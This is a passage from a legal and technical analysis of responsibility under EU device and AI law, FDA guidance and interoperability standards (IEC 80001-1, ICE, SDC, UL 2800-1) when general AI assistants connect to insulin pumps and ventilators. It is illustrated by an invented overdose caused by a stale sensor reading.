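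The patient is also a "natural person", the term Article 16 uses, so a very literal reading might make her the manufacturer of her own pump. The legislators are very unlikely to have intended this. The MDR regulates devices that someone supplies on the market or puts into service, and she has supplied nothing to anyone. If she published her connector with instructions for others, she would have a weaker defence, especially if she did so as part of a business.

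App stores have a somewhat different position in Europe than in the United States. Guidance from June 2025 sets out duties for platforms that offer medical software in Europe, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU confirms app stores and developers are subject to medical device laws* (2025). A's directory of connectors might therefore give A some duties even if C is the manufacturer.

### Hospitals that build their own connection

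A hospital can use a device without CE marking if it made the device itself and meets the conditions in Article 5(5) of the MDR. The hospital must not transfer the device to another legal entity, and it must make and use the device under a suitable quality management system. It must document the design, publish a declaration about the device, review experience from its use and meet the relevant safety requirements of Annex I. It must also justify why no equivalent device on the market could meet its patients' needs well enough. The exemption does not cover devices made on an industrial scale.

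A hospital could plausibly use this exemption for a connector between its own infusion pumps and software it developed for one ward. The hospital's engineers would know which pumps the connector could reach, could test it on each model, and would be accountable for the result.

The exemption fits A's assistant badly. The hospital subscribes to the assistant and did not make it, and company B can replace the underlying model without the hospital's involvement. The hospital would struggle to document a design it can't see. If the assistant also chose among all the equipment on the network, the hospital would have to explain the medical need for combinations its staff had not selected. Restricting the assistant to two pump models and a fixed set of commands would make the documentation easier, but the assistant would then no longer choose its devices freely. A patient who connects the assistant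 to a device at home is not a health institution and cannot use the exemption.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act covers general AI systems as well as medical ones, so it could have applied to assistants that fall outside the MDR. However, its strict requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems, and for medical products the test for high-risk status depends on the MDR. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text of Article 6(1), which sets two conditions. First, the AI system must be a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, which include the MDR, or its provider must intend it as a "safety component" of such a product. Second, the product must need an assessment by an outside body under that law.

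Software that A sold for dosing insulin would meet both conditions, because it would be a class IIb or III device and a notified body would have to assess it. A provider is the party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and document the system.

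A general assistant with no medical purpose is not a medical device, so it could be high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act only as a safety component. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) amended this part of the Act. AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its provider describes it as a convenience. AI that serves only user assistance, automation or convenience, with no bearing on safety, is excluded.

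A has a good argument that Article 6(1) does not cover its assistant, even though the assistant can overdose its user. The article requires the AI system to be "intended to be used" as a safety component of the product, and A did not design the assistant as part of D's pump. The introduction to the amending law also states that an AI system does not perform a safety function merely because it works within a regulated product. D could not make the same argument if it built the assistant into its pump to set doses. Under Article 25(3), a manufacturer that sells a high-risk safety component with its product under its own name is also the provider of the AI.

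Annex III of the Act also lists uses that are high-risk regardless of product law. The list includes deciding which emergency calls to answer first, but not controlling an insulin pump at home.

The Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" fits A's situation fairly well, since it covers uses outside the intended purpose that result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. But Article 9 requires only providers of high-risk systems to analyse such misuse. If A's assistant is not high-risk, A has no duty under that article to assess the risks of someone connecting it to a pump.

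### Who becomes the provider

Article 25 assigns the provider's duties to any distributor, importer, deployer or "other third-party" that changes the intended purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. The original company is then no longer the provider of that particular system. A deployer is a party that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity.

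A start-up that sells A's assistant for managing insulin becomes the provider under the AI Act and the manufacturer under the MDR. Khan and Saeed reach the same conclusion for a company that gives a medical purpose to a product based on a general-purpose model.

A hospital could also become a provider. If it configures the assistant to adjust infusion pumps, writes a protocol for staff and uses the arrangement daily, it has given the system a new purpose. A nurse who asks the assistant once to lower an infusion rate has probably only used it in a way A did not intend. Article 25 does not define the boundary between these two cases.

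Whether the hospital's new purpose makes the system high-risk again depends on the MDR. If the hospital sells nothing and meets the conditions for an in-house device, it has fewer duties under the MDR and the device needs no notified body. On a plain reading, the device then fails the second condition of Article 6(1) of the AI Act, so the hospital does not become the provider of a high-risk system. If the hospital does not qualify for the in-house exemption, the arrangement needs the normal assessment, and the hospital is responsible under both laws.

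The patient is unlikely to become a provider. The Act does not count her as a deployer, because she uses the assistant for a personal purpose. Article 25 also covers third parties, and the personal-use exception applies only to deployers' obligations, so the wording does not entirely rule her out. But her arrangement would have to be high-risk, and a private combination that she supplies to no one probably would not need assessment by a notified body. If she wrote the connector herself and A made no medical claim, neither law gives anyone the duties of a manufacturer or provider for the software that chose the dose. D remains responsible for the pump and E for the sensor.

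C's position under the AI Act depends on what the connector does. A program that translates commands by fixed rules does not infer anything from its input, so it is not an AI system under the Act's definition, though it can still be an accessory under the MDR. If C is a volunteer who publishes the code outside any commercial activity, even the MDR may not apply, because both laws define supply on the market as a commercial activity. Giving the connector away does not by itself exempt a company, because free products can be part of a business.

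### What suppliers owe the new provider

A hospital or start-up that becomes the provider needs to know how the assistant and its model work. Under the 2026 amendment, if Article 25 shifts the provider's duties from A to the start-up, A must supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow targeted access for testing. For the bedtime order, this information should include anything A knows about how the assistant handles old sensor readings.

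But A can avoid these duties by clearly specifying in its terms that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". A company that doesn't want medical customers has an obvious reason to write this, and perhaps a good one, since it may not have tested the assistant for medicine. The party that ignores the warning still becomes the provider and has to document the system, even though A is not required to help.

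Article 25 also covers suppliers whose products form part of a high-risk system. The provider and each supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The amended text expressly includes suppliers of AI models, so it would cover B. The article exempts tools and components, other than general-purpose models, that are available to the public under a free and open-source licence. C could therefore publish an open-source connector without signing an agreement with everybody who uses it, but the exception would not apply to B's model even if the model were open.

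B has separate duties as the maker of a general-purpose model. It must give documentation to companies that build systems on the model, whether or not those systems are medical. Khan and Saeed doubt that this will always work, because a provider further down the chain may have no contractual means of getting the documents from a foreign model company, yet must still meet every requirement itself. They recommend making the documents a condition of purchase. They also point out that a model's maker can change the clinical behaviour of a finished product by retraining the model, without the hospital having done anything, which is how the invented overdose began.

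These supply duties apply only if a high-risk system has a provider. If A successfully argues that its assistant is not high-risk, and the patient makes the connection herself, C and B have no such provider to make an agreement with.

### What deployers owe

Under Article 26, a hospital that uses a high-risk system must follow its instructions and assign people with the necessary training, authority and support to oversee it. The hospital must monitor the system and suspend its use if it may present a risk. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. If the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty could cover the kind of error in the invented example, because a ten-minute-old glucose value might be acceptable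 for a daily report but useless for setting a dose.

The duties in Article 26 also apply only to high-risk systems. A hospital that buys certified AI software for its pumps will have to meet them. A hospital that lets staff use A's general assistant with those pumps may have no duties under Article 26, unless it has made the system high-risk by changing its purpose. It would then also have the more demanding duties of a provider. The patient at home has none of these duties, and a rule requiring her to monitor the assistant would achieve little while she slept.

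### The postponement and the dispute over medical devices

None of the AI Act's rules on high-risk medical devices apply yet. The Act's general application date was originally 2 August 2026, with a further year for AI in regulated products. The Union published an amending law on 24 July 2026, which entered into force three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It postponed the rules to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Article 6(1), including medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 25 and 26 are among the postponed rules, so a hospital that repurposes an assistant today cannot become a provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, and only the MDR can make it answerable as a manufacturer.

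Some products will have even longer to comply. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a device before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. For a device built on B's model, how long this exemption lasts will depend largely on whether a new version of the model counts as such a change.

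The amendment also lets the European Commission limit parts of the AI Act where a product law protects people at least as well. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027, and Article 25 is among the provisions they could limit. The Commission might decide, for instance, that Article 16 of the MDR already covers some changes of purpose. But Article 16 applies to someone who changes the purpose of a medical device, while Article 25 can apply to someone who gives a medical purpose to an assistant that was never a device.

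A larger change is still under discussion. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would revise the MDR and move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Almost none of the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section B. Articles 25 and 26 would no longer apply to AI in medical devices. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the Commission would instead have to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopted detailed rules under the MDR.

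In negotiations on the 2026 amendment, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament agreed on 7 May to leave medical devices in Section A. The final law keeps them there but moves machinery to Section B. Gleiss Lutz concluded that the proposal for medical devices would therefore not go ahead. The industry association MedTech Europe took a different view, describing the MDR revision as the "critical vehicle" for concerns that the amendment had left unresolved. It also reported that Parliament had wanted to put the AI requirements into the product laws.

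The proposal was still pending in July, when the German Medical Association (2026) was campaigning against it. The association warned of legal uncertainty and lower patient safety, and asked legislators to drop the proposal or else copy the AI Act's technical requirements and the deployers' duties in Article 26 into the MDR. This fallback does not mention Article 25, the rule for a party that turns a general assistant into a medical one. If the Union adopted it, hospitals would keep their duties as users of certified AI, but Article 25 would no longer apply to medical devices.

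## What manufacturers and hospitals owe when they connect devices

Even if company A's assistant falls outside device law, company D is still the manufacturer of the pump, which has an interface that other products can reach. D's duties for that interface come mostly from guidance, and a hospital that networks such devices relies on technical standards. Most of these documents are older than today's AI assistants, and few are directly binding.

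### The FDA's guidance on interfaces

The FDA's *Design Considerations and Pre-market Submission Recommendations for Interoperable Medical Devices* (2017) covers any medical device that can exchange information with another product and use that information, which includes sending or obeying commands. It defines an "electronic interface" as both the connection, such as a USB port or wireless link, and the information that travels over it. The guidance isn't binding, but the FDA's quality system rules require manufacturers to manage their devices' risks, including those an interface creates.

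The device manufacturer should first decide what each interface is for. It should specify which products may connect, whether the interface only sends data or also accepts commands, which commands are acceptable, and how timely the data must be.

D should also work out who will use the interface. The FDA's list includes clinicians, patients, hospital engineers, IT staff and "system integrators", who combine products into a larger system. The agency considers integrators responsible for that system's safe operation. A does something similar when its assistant joins a sensor to a pump, but the guidance is for device manufacturers, so it adds no duty for A. In *Design Considerations and Pre-market Submission Recommendations for Interoperable Medical Devices*, an FDA webinar about the guidance, Agler added attackers to the people a manufacturer should consider. Neither group includes an assistant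 that uses the patient's own password.

The risk analysis should cover intended and unintended access, invalid commands, and wrong data in a valid form. In one of the FDA's examples, a device sends a patient's weight in kilograms and the receiving device reads it as pounds. A 70 kg patient would then appear to weigh about 32 kg, and a dose based on weight would be less than half what it should be.

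The amount of testing depends on the risk. If an infusion pump changes its settings using data from a ventilator, a pulse oximeter and a blood pressure monitor, the FDA wants complete test reports. For a blood pressure monitor that only lets a computer download old readings, a summary may be enough. If a device is meant to connect to a few named products, the manufacturer can test it with those products. If it is meant to connect to many, the manufacturer can test it against the interface's specification and with some representative products. The manufacturer should also check that the device stays safe when someone connects it to the wrong system or sends it values outside the permitted range. It should check too that only authorised people, devices and systems can exchange information with the device.

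The invented overdose would probably get past all these checks, because the dose is within the pump's limits and the order arrives with the patient's authority.

Finally, the label should explain how to connect to the interface, whether the connection is meant to control another device, and what users should not do with it. If D designed the pump for only a few controllers, the label should list them by version and tell users not to connect anything else. If the interface is only for D's technicians, the label should state that.

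### Whether a pump maker should expect an assistant

The FDA accepts that a manufacturer can't be responsible for every use outside an interface's purpose, but the manufacturer should address "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It should also have a documented process for deciding what is foreseeable, and apply it throughout the device's life, including to information it gathers after sale. A use that nobody would have predicted when D designed the pump can therefore become foreseeable later, even if the pump hasn't changed.

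The guidance does not mention AI assistants, so the answer has to come from this general test. In 2017, D could fairly have ignored them, but by late 2026 patients were connecting assistants to their glucose and pump data. A company whose pump accepts remote dose commands would find it hard to argue that an assistant ordering a dose was unforeseeable, even if no such case had been documented.

D has a better argument if its pump accepts commands only from D's own phone app over an encrypted link. But an assistant that can tap buttons on a phone could still use D's app as the patient does, and the pump could not detect the difference.

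If the use is foreseeable, D has to assess the risk and reduce it to an acceptable level, but it does not have to make the use work or test every assistant on the market. The FDA suggests changing the device's design, changing how it is meant to connect, or adding warnings. D could require the wearer to confirm remote doses on the pump, limit the total insulin that remote orders can deliver in an hour, or have the pump reject orders without a recent glucose reading.

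A warning in the manual would be cheaper, and the FDA specifically mentions warnings against foreseeable harmful uses. But a warning is weak protection against an error that could kill someone in her sleep, especially once D knows that patients are ignoring it.

If safe use depends on a measure that someone else must take, such as the system's installer, D should identify that measure in its risk analysis. For example, D could specify that any controller must reject glucose readings more than ten minutes old. But if A and company C, which wrote the connector, are not device manufacturers, the guidance does not require either of them to follow that instruction.

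The FDA also encourages manufacturers to publish their interface requirements, because this reduces misuse. C could use D's published requirements to write a safer connector. But publishing them would also make connectors easier to write, and D could then hardly claim that it didn't expect one.

ZVEI, a German association of electrical manufacturers, describes a similar duty in Europe. According to its *IT security in medical technology and hospital IT* (2017), companies that "expect or intend" their devices to be used in IT networks must assess the risks at the interfaces from the design phase. If they cannot reduce a risk for technical reasons, they must tell the user or patient. Under that wording, a pump maker that expects outside connections must plan for them even if it does not want them.

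### The maker and the responsible organisation

Hospital equipment such as ventilators and infusion pumps also has to meet IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In the standard, "essential performance" means the clinical functions a device cannot lose without unacceptable risk. The FDA recommends that manufacturers check whether using an interface degrades these functions.

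Under IEC 60601-1, a maker that intends its equipment to connect to an IT network must include some information about this in the accompanying documents. IEC's *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2010), a companion standard known as IEC 80001-1, summarises this rule and recommends describing how to connect the device, how it transfers information and what it needs from the network. The documents should also warn of what could go wrong if the network fails or someone misuses the connection.

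This information goes to the "responsible organisation", a term both standards use. IEC 80001-1 defines it as the body accountable for the use and maintenance of a network that includes a medical device. This can be a hospital, a private clinician or a telehealth company. The organisation has to manage the risks of the connection because the device's maker may have no control over what else is on the network.

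Responsibility shifts back to the maker if one company specifies a complete device with its own network. A hospital that installs such a system as instructed does not need to apply IEC 80001-1 to the installation. If the hospital then adds something the maker did not specify, the standard applies to the addition. A general assistant will nearly always be such an addition.

This division works best when the maker expected the connection. If a data port is meant only for service technicians, the ventilator's documentation may contain little more than an instruction not to use it. The hospital would then have to manage the risk without most of the information it needs.

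### How IEC 80001-1 works

According to *Pathways, technology and the patient*, reports of cyberattacks on American hospitals led to a review of the risks of networked devices, and *IEC 80001-1* followed in 2010. The standard applies after a hospital has acquired a device, when no single manufacturer takes responsibility for the network. The hospital has to protect safety, effectiveness, and the security of its data and systems. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk, so the hospital's management has to choose one.

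Management must also provide staff and money, and appoint a "medical IT-network risk manager", who may be an employee or an outside contractor. Ahlbrandt, Röhrig and colleagues describe this person as a mediator between the clinical, medical device and IT departments, who gathers the facts about risk that are usually scattered across those departments. Device manufacturers and other technology suppliers must provide information for this work.

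Before connecting a device, the hospital describes the equipment and the network and identifies what could cause harm. It estimates each risk, reduces those it finds unacceptable and records what remains in a risk management file. Once the network is live, the hospital monitors it and investigates events that could affect it.

Changes go through the same process, but the hospital can avoid a full analysis every time by issuing a "change permit", which allows a specified type of change within fixed limits. Replacing a failed network switch with an identical one might qualify.

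The 2010 edition also introduced the responsibility agreement, which can be a contract or another document or set of documents defining the responsibilities of everyone involved. *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical device* (2014), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization, gives the example of a software upgrade to a network switch. Such upgrades have already disrupted medical devices. Somebody needs to find out which devices the upgrade could affect, check them against the new software and prepare a way to undo the upgrade. The agreement would set out who starts this work, who notifies whom and when, and how the others must respond.

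The report's other examples include remote or automated programming of infusion pumps. It recommends involving the relevant parties during planning and making sure each knows and accepts its role. A hospital can also use the agreement to obtain information missing from a supplier's standard documents. These arrangements would suit an assistant well if A were willing to sign the agreement.

### The 2021 edition

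The second edition, published in Britain as BSI's *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2021), extends beyond networks with medical devices to "health IT systems", which can include other health software. Its introduction mentions cloud services run by third parties, which describes A's assistant fairly well, since the model runs on somebody else's servers. The hospital's duties now run from buying a system to taking it out of service. The standard follows the structure of ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management.

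The new edition no longer has a separate clause on the responsibility agreement, but it has clauses on assigning roles and accountabilities within the organisation and on communication and consultation. According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy that sells advice on such standards, hospitals must involve outside parties such as suppliers, evaluate their safety measures before any change to a system, and write a report on the remaining risks.

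Otherwise, the consultancy calls many of the requirements too banal, too abstract or too complicated, and considers the older editions much more helpful. One requirement, for instance, is that a process must ensure a "communication mechanism", which would be hard to check. The 2010 edition and its guidance on agreements may still be more useful to a hospital that wants A to give a week's notice before changing its model.

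### An assistant in an intensive care unit

Suppose an intensive care unit has ventilators from one company and patient monitors from another, all on the hospital's general network. The doctors want A's assistant to summarise each patient's night before the morning round. It will read data from both but send them no commands.

Under either edition of IEC 80001-1, the hospital must assess the risks before it connects the assistant. Adding the assistant changes the network even though the ventilators and monitors stay the same. Its requests for data might delay alarms that use the same network. The assistant might also mix up two patients or present an old reading as current.

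The risk manager needs information from each supplier. The monitor maker knows how often its devices send readings and how much extra traffic they can handle. The ventilator maker knows whether the port that supplies data also accepts commands. Company A knows what access the assistant needs and how it handles missing values, although it may have to ask company B about the model. The hospital might then give the assistant read-only access, test it on spare equipment and record the remaining risk.

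A few months later, the unit wants the assistant to lower a ventilator's oxygen setting whenever a patient's blood oxygen is high. This may require only a new credential, but the hospital has to assess the risks again because the assistant could now harm a patient directly by adjusting the wrong ventilator or acting on an old reading. A change permit for routine updates to the summaries should not cover the new function.

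The ventilator maker's documents should show whether it designed the interface for outside control. If it did, it should already have tested that function and stated its limits, and separate technical standards cover how one device may command another. If it didn't, the hospital has to produce the safety evidence itself, and in Europe it may also take on a manufacturer's duties.

Both device makers should revisit their risk analyses once they learn that hospitals are connecting the devices this way. A delay of several seconds in the monitor's readings may be harmless when a nurse reads the screen but dangerous when the reading sets the next treatment. A, which makes the assistant, has no such duty unless its product is a medical device or a contract requires it, even though the assistant is the only new part of the system.

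The hospital could also follow the standard and still underestimate the danger. The Johner Institute reports that, under the 2021 edition, organisations should assume the most likely case when they evaluate a risk. The most likely result of an old reading is a slightly wrong oxygen setting that a nurse soon corrects. The hospital most needs to prevent a much rarer result, in which a patient gets too little oxygen for several minutes.

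### How widely hospitals apply the standard

The available evidence suggests that few hospitals have fully adopted IEC 80001-1, though none of it provides a reliable count. Fitzgerald's master's dissertation, *Risk Management Process for Physiological Monitors on a Medical IT Network* (2017), surveyed IT and clinical engineering managers across Ireland and found low awareness and adoption of the standard. The top three obstacles were limited knowledge of the standard, unclear roles and responsibilities, and network governance. The standard exists largely to settle roles and governance, so it seems that many hospitals lacked what they needed to start adopting it.

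Organisations that tried to adopt IEC 80001-1 also had trouble. *Revising IEC 80001-1* (MacMahon, Cooper and McCaffery, 2018) describes case studies of a large American healthcare organisation, an Austrian cancer therapy unit and an Australian health service. Senior managers saw no clear return on the investment, IT and biomedical engineering departments did not work closely together, and staff found the standard too complex. Hospitals that had already suffered a virus or lost patient records were more willing to do the work. The committee responsible for the standard used these findings to prepare the 2021 edition, so the findings don't show how that edition has performed.

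German hospitals commonly keep IT and medical technology in separate departments. Willing, Dresen and colleagues (2020) interviewed representatives of 16 mostly large hospitals for *Analyzing medical device connectivity and its effect on cyber security*. Eleven had separate departments, and only two had merged them. The university hospitals in the sample had about 25,000 powered medical devices each on average, of which typically around 3,600 were on a network. The interviews did not cover IEC 80001-1, but these counts give some idea of how much equipment a risk manager would have to track.

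In 2026, DHInsights reported a survey in which a third of respondents named unclear ownership, fragmented responsibility and weak coordination between departments as the greatest obstacle to securing connected medical devices. The survey was about security, but a hospital that hasn't decided who secures its ventilators probably hasn't decided who would assess an assistant connected to them.

### Where the standard does not reach

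Hospitals have to follow IEC 80001-1 only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. *Health IT Risk Management*, published by AAMI, the American association for medical instrumentation, presents the series to hospital executives as voluntary consensus standards. The standard's "shall" requirements apply only to those who claim to comply with it. The Johner Institute notes that the standard is not harmonised in Europe, so following it has no special weight there as proof of meeting legal requirements.

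Some national laws regulate the same situation. Germany's ordinance for operators of medical devices, which the Johner Institute quotes, allows them to use a device connected to software or other objects only if the combination is suitable, considering the intended purpose and the safety of patients, staff and others. A German hospital that connected an assistant to its ventilators would therefore need good grounds for thinking the combination was safe, even if it had never read the standard. A hospital can also write the standard into its purchasing contracts and require A to provide information, give notice of changes and help with testing. These terms give the hospital a claim against A only if A accepts them, and a small hospital buying an ordinary subscription may have little bargaining power.

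A patient at home usually has no organisation to do any of this. The 2010 edition of IEC 80001-1 excludes personal use where the patient is also the operator and the responsible organisation. But if a patient uses a device at home under a healthcare provider's supervision or instruction, the standard treats that provider as the responsible organisation.

The standard may or may not apply to the woman in the invented example. If a diabetes clinic prescribed her pump and supervises its use, it could be the responsible organisation for the pump. But she connected the assistant herself, and the clinic can't assess a connection it doesn't know about. It could ask about assistants at her appointments, as it might ask about other medicines, and warn her if her pump's instructions rule them out. If she bought the pump herself and manages it alone, the standard does not apply, and D's instructions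 may be the only safety information she has about the connection.

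## Standards for one device controlling another

Engineers have worked since the 2000s on safe ways for one hospital device to command another. Two designs are the Integrated Clinical Environment (ICE), which began in the United States, and Service-oriented Device Connectivity (SDC). Both are voluntary and are written for operating theatres, intensive care units and similar settings, so they would not normally cover an insulin pump at home. But they show how manufacturers can divide responsibility when they plan for one product to control another.

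### The Integrated Clinical Environment

Most acute-care devices do not work with those of other manufacturers, according to AAMI's *Medical Devices and Medical Systems* (2019). This standard sets general requirements for combining them into one system around a single seriously ill patient. It grew out of the MD PnP Program at Massachusetts General Hospital, and the standards body ASTM International first published it in 2009 as F2761. AAMI took it over ten years later as AAMI 2700-1 and kept the original content. The MD PnP Program's page *ICE Standard* lists among the standard's uses closed-loop control and safety interlocks, which block an action while a dangerous condition lasts.

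Each device in the design reports its measurements and accepts commands through an interface. A network controller connects the devices and carries their messages. The supervisor runs the clinical apps, which interpret the data and decide what to do, and gives staff a screen for overseeing the apps.

A data logger records the messages and events. AAMI's *Medical devices and medical systems* (2022), a later part of the standard, compares it to the "black box recorder" of other industries. The records help investigators check whether the system worked as intended, but the logger does not have to monitor the patient in real time.

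### Stopping an opioid pump

The usual example is a pump that lets patients give themselves an opioid, such as morphine, by pressing a button as they recover from an operation. The pump limits how often the button works, but a patient can still get too much if a nurse enters the wrong drug concentration or a visitor presses the button while she sleeps. Opioids slow breathing, and a large overdose can stop it. An ordinary pump has no sensor on the patient, so it will continue to allow doses even when her breathing slows.

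*An Overview of Regulatory and Trust Issues for the Integrated Clinical Environment* shows how a supervisor can prevent this. A pulse oximeter and a monitor that counts breaths send their readings to the supervisor, where an app combines them and controls the pump.

Suppose the app is set to stop the pump if the patient takes fewer than 8 breaths a minute and her blood oxygen is below 90% (both thresholds are invented). When her breathing slows to 6 breaths a minute and her oxygen falls to 87%, the app checks that both readings are recent and belong to her, orders the pump to stop and calls a nurse. The pump confirms that it has stopped, and the logger stores the readings, the order and the confirmation.

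The app's maker has to make a difficult choice about when the app should stop the pump. An oximeter that slips off a finger can show a low value even though the patient is well. If the app stopped the pump at every low reading, patients would often be in pain for no reason, and nurses might switch the app off. Requiring both sensors to agree prevents many of these false alarms, but it could also delay a stop that the patient needs.

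The maker must also plan for a broken connection, because a stop order can't reach the pump if the network has failed. One solution is to have the supervisor regularly renew the pump's permission to run, for example every 30 seconds. If the permission expires, the pump stops by itself. This works for opioids because stopping is usually safer. The patient may be in pain, but she is less likely to stop breathing.

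With the parts separated like this, investigators can often trace a failure to one party. If the pump ignored a valid stop order, its manufacturer has to explain why. If the app received good readings but sent no order, the app's maker has to explain. If the hospital attached the oximeter to the wrong patient, the hospital is accountable. Tracing failures this way depends on good records, and the MD PnP Program's *DataLogger* describes event logging as necessary to address the regulatory and liability concerns about networked devices.

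The general part of the standard was only meant to be a start, and its foreword lists four more planned parts, including one on supervision. The part AAMI published in 2022 covers the data logger rather than the supervisor, which makes the clinical decisions.

### Providers and consumers in SDC

SDC does not need a central supervisor. A product that offers data or functions to others is a "provider", and a product that uses them is a "consumer". One product can be both. If an app adjusts a ventilator, the ventilator is the provider and the app is the consumer.

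The consumer finds the provider on the network and opens an encrypted connection. It then retrieves the device's description of itself, the Medical Data Information Base (MDIB). This lists the device's parts, measurements, alarms and settings, along with the operations that other products may invoke. A separate set of entries holds the current values. IHE's *Service-oriented Device Point-of-care Interoperability (SDPi)* (2026), a detailed specification for using SDC in products, explains that this separation saves network traffic. The consumer needs the whole description only once, and after that the device can send just the changes.

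A ventilator's description might include its oxygen setting, currently 60%, and an operation for changing it to anything from 21 to 100%. The consumer invokes the operation with a new value, and the ventilator's software accepts or rejects it. If the manufacturer offers no operation for a setting, other products cannot change that setting through SDC. The manufacturer therefore controls which changes other products can request, but has less control over the reasons for those requests.

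Two devices can exchange valid messages and still harm a patient, so ISO/IEEE's *Health informatics* (2024), part 10700 of the IEEE 11073 series, adds duties for each role. (IEEE is an international engineering association that develops technical standards.) The provider's manufacturer can specify only what its own device should contribute, such as delivering the requested oxygen concentration accurately. The consumer's manufacturer can specify what the devices should achieve together, such as keeping a patient's blood oxygen between 92 and 96%, and what it needs from each provider to do so.

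Each manufacturer remains responsible for its own product, including its risk analysis, testing, ease of use and labelling. The system's owner, typically a hospital, is responsible for integrating the products, and an administrator runs and maintains the system. The owner and administrator also take on any duties the manufacturers' documents assign them, such as providing enough network capacity. These responsibilities resemble the hospital's role under IEC 80001-1.

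The provider's manufacturer can protect itself further by specifying what a consumer must do for safe use and by restricting access to consumers that conform to the relevant parts of the standard. A ventilator could therefore send its readings to many products but accept commands from only a few.

The company that makes the controlling product has to define the combined function. Device law often leaves this open when nobody sells the devices as a set. But part 10700 covers only the basic requirements and recommends that manufacturers follow further parts for measurements, alerts and external control.

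### The missing part on external control

The part that would matter most for an assistant is unfinished. The project page for IEEE's *Standard for Alert Provisioning by Participants in a Service-Oriented Device Connectivity (SDC)* also gives the status of the related parts as of November 2026:

| Part of IEEE 11073 | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 10700 | Basic requirements for every participant | Published |
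| 10701 | Exchange of measurements | Published |
| 10702 | Alerts | In development |
| 10703 | External control | In development |
| 10107 | Standard terms for control commands | In development |

IHE, an organisation that writes specifications for connecting health technology, expects part 10703 in 2027. Its own SDPi specification has four profiles, for connecting devices, reporting data, sending alerts and controlling devices from outside. The control profile would let one system start a blood pressure reading, set a ventilator's breathing rate or adjust an infusion pump. The May 2026 edition only indicates the general direction of this profile, and IHE will not add even basic controls before version 3.0. Practical testing is at a similar stage. IHE-Europe's *Plugathon* (2026) describes a developers' event that concentrates on connectivity and reporting.

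A company can already build external control with SDC, because the published core standards include remote control. But it has no shared safety requirements to follow. Unless one company makes both the ventilator and the controller, the two manufacturers have to decide between themselves who checks what.

### Safety of the whole system

AAMI/UL's *Standard for Safety for Medical Device Interoperability* (UL 2800-1, 2019) addresses this division of work without requiring a particular network design. It applies to medical devices, the equipment that connects them and the systems that companies or hospitals build from them. UL Standards & Engagement (2022) later split it into four documents without changing the technical content.

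Every organisation involved must assess the weaknesses of its own product, understand and follow the published specifications of the products it connects to, and give the other organisations the information they need. If a monitor sends a reading every five seconds, its manufacturer should disclose that, and the controller's manufacturer should design for it. The standard also covers testing, changes after installation and products bought from other companies. A company that built a ventilator controller on company B's foundation model might have to treat the model as a bought product, with its own specification and tests.

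UL 2800-1 calls this "shared responsibility", which companies could use as an excuse to blame each other. To prevent this, the standard requires the organisations to state unambiguously who will meet each requirement, and suggests that they can use these disclosures in their contracts. This helps companies that have agreed to work together, but it can't make an unwilling company take part.

### Closed loops

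An automatic controller needs further safeguards. IEC 60601-1-10 supplements the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment. It covers controllers that use feedback from a sensor on the body to adjust a bodily variable by delivering or removing energy or a substance, such as electricity, oxygen or a drug. The FDA's nonbinding 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices refers to this standard and advises manufacturers on the technical questions such devices raise.

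*Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2025) applies both documents to devices that stimulate nerves, such as implants for epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. In the paper's account, a clinician chooses the target, the dose limits and the basic rules. The controller compares each measurement with the target and changes the dose within those limits. If a signal has an unexpected value, the controller switches to a "fallback mode". There is also an emergency stop.

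The clinical team has less to do from minute to minute, but Marks and colleagues argue that it is no less responsible. The team still configures the sensors, watches for alerts and checks that the treatment is working, so staff need a reasonably accurate idea of how the controller behaves. IEC 60601-1-10 therefore requires the display to communicate the controller's state, mode and intent "in a way that matches the operator's mental model". For example, a nurse should be able to tell whether a ventilator's oxygen setting is steady because the patient is stable or because the controller has stopped working.

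These safeguards apply to the whole loop of sensor, controller and treatment device. In an ICE or SDC system, these components may come from three different companies, so a fault in one component can require a safe response from another company's component.

### One change to a ventilator's oxygen

Suppose an intensive care patient is receiving 60% oxygen and his blood oxygen is 99%. He is getting more oxygen than he needs, and high concentrations can damage the lungs over time. A certified controller, designed to keep blood oxygen between 92% and 96%, sends the ventilator a command to lower the setting to 45%. The controller communicates through SDC and takes its readings from a separate monitor. Since part 10703 is not available, the following division of checks is a reasonable reading of the other standards.

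When a controller sends an order to a ventilator, the controller's manufacturer has to make sure that the order goes to the intended ventilator, and the ventilator's manufacturer has to make sure that the ventilator accepts orders only from permitted controllers. Digital certificates can support both checks if the hospital manages them properly. A list of permitted device names is not enough because, as Gerlach and Fischer point out in describing their SDC-to-MCP gateway, a matching identifier does not prove that a device is genuine. Certificates also don't show which patient is connected to which device. The hospital needs a reliable procedure for that, or the controller may adjust one patient's oxygen using another's readings.

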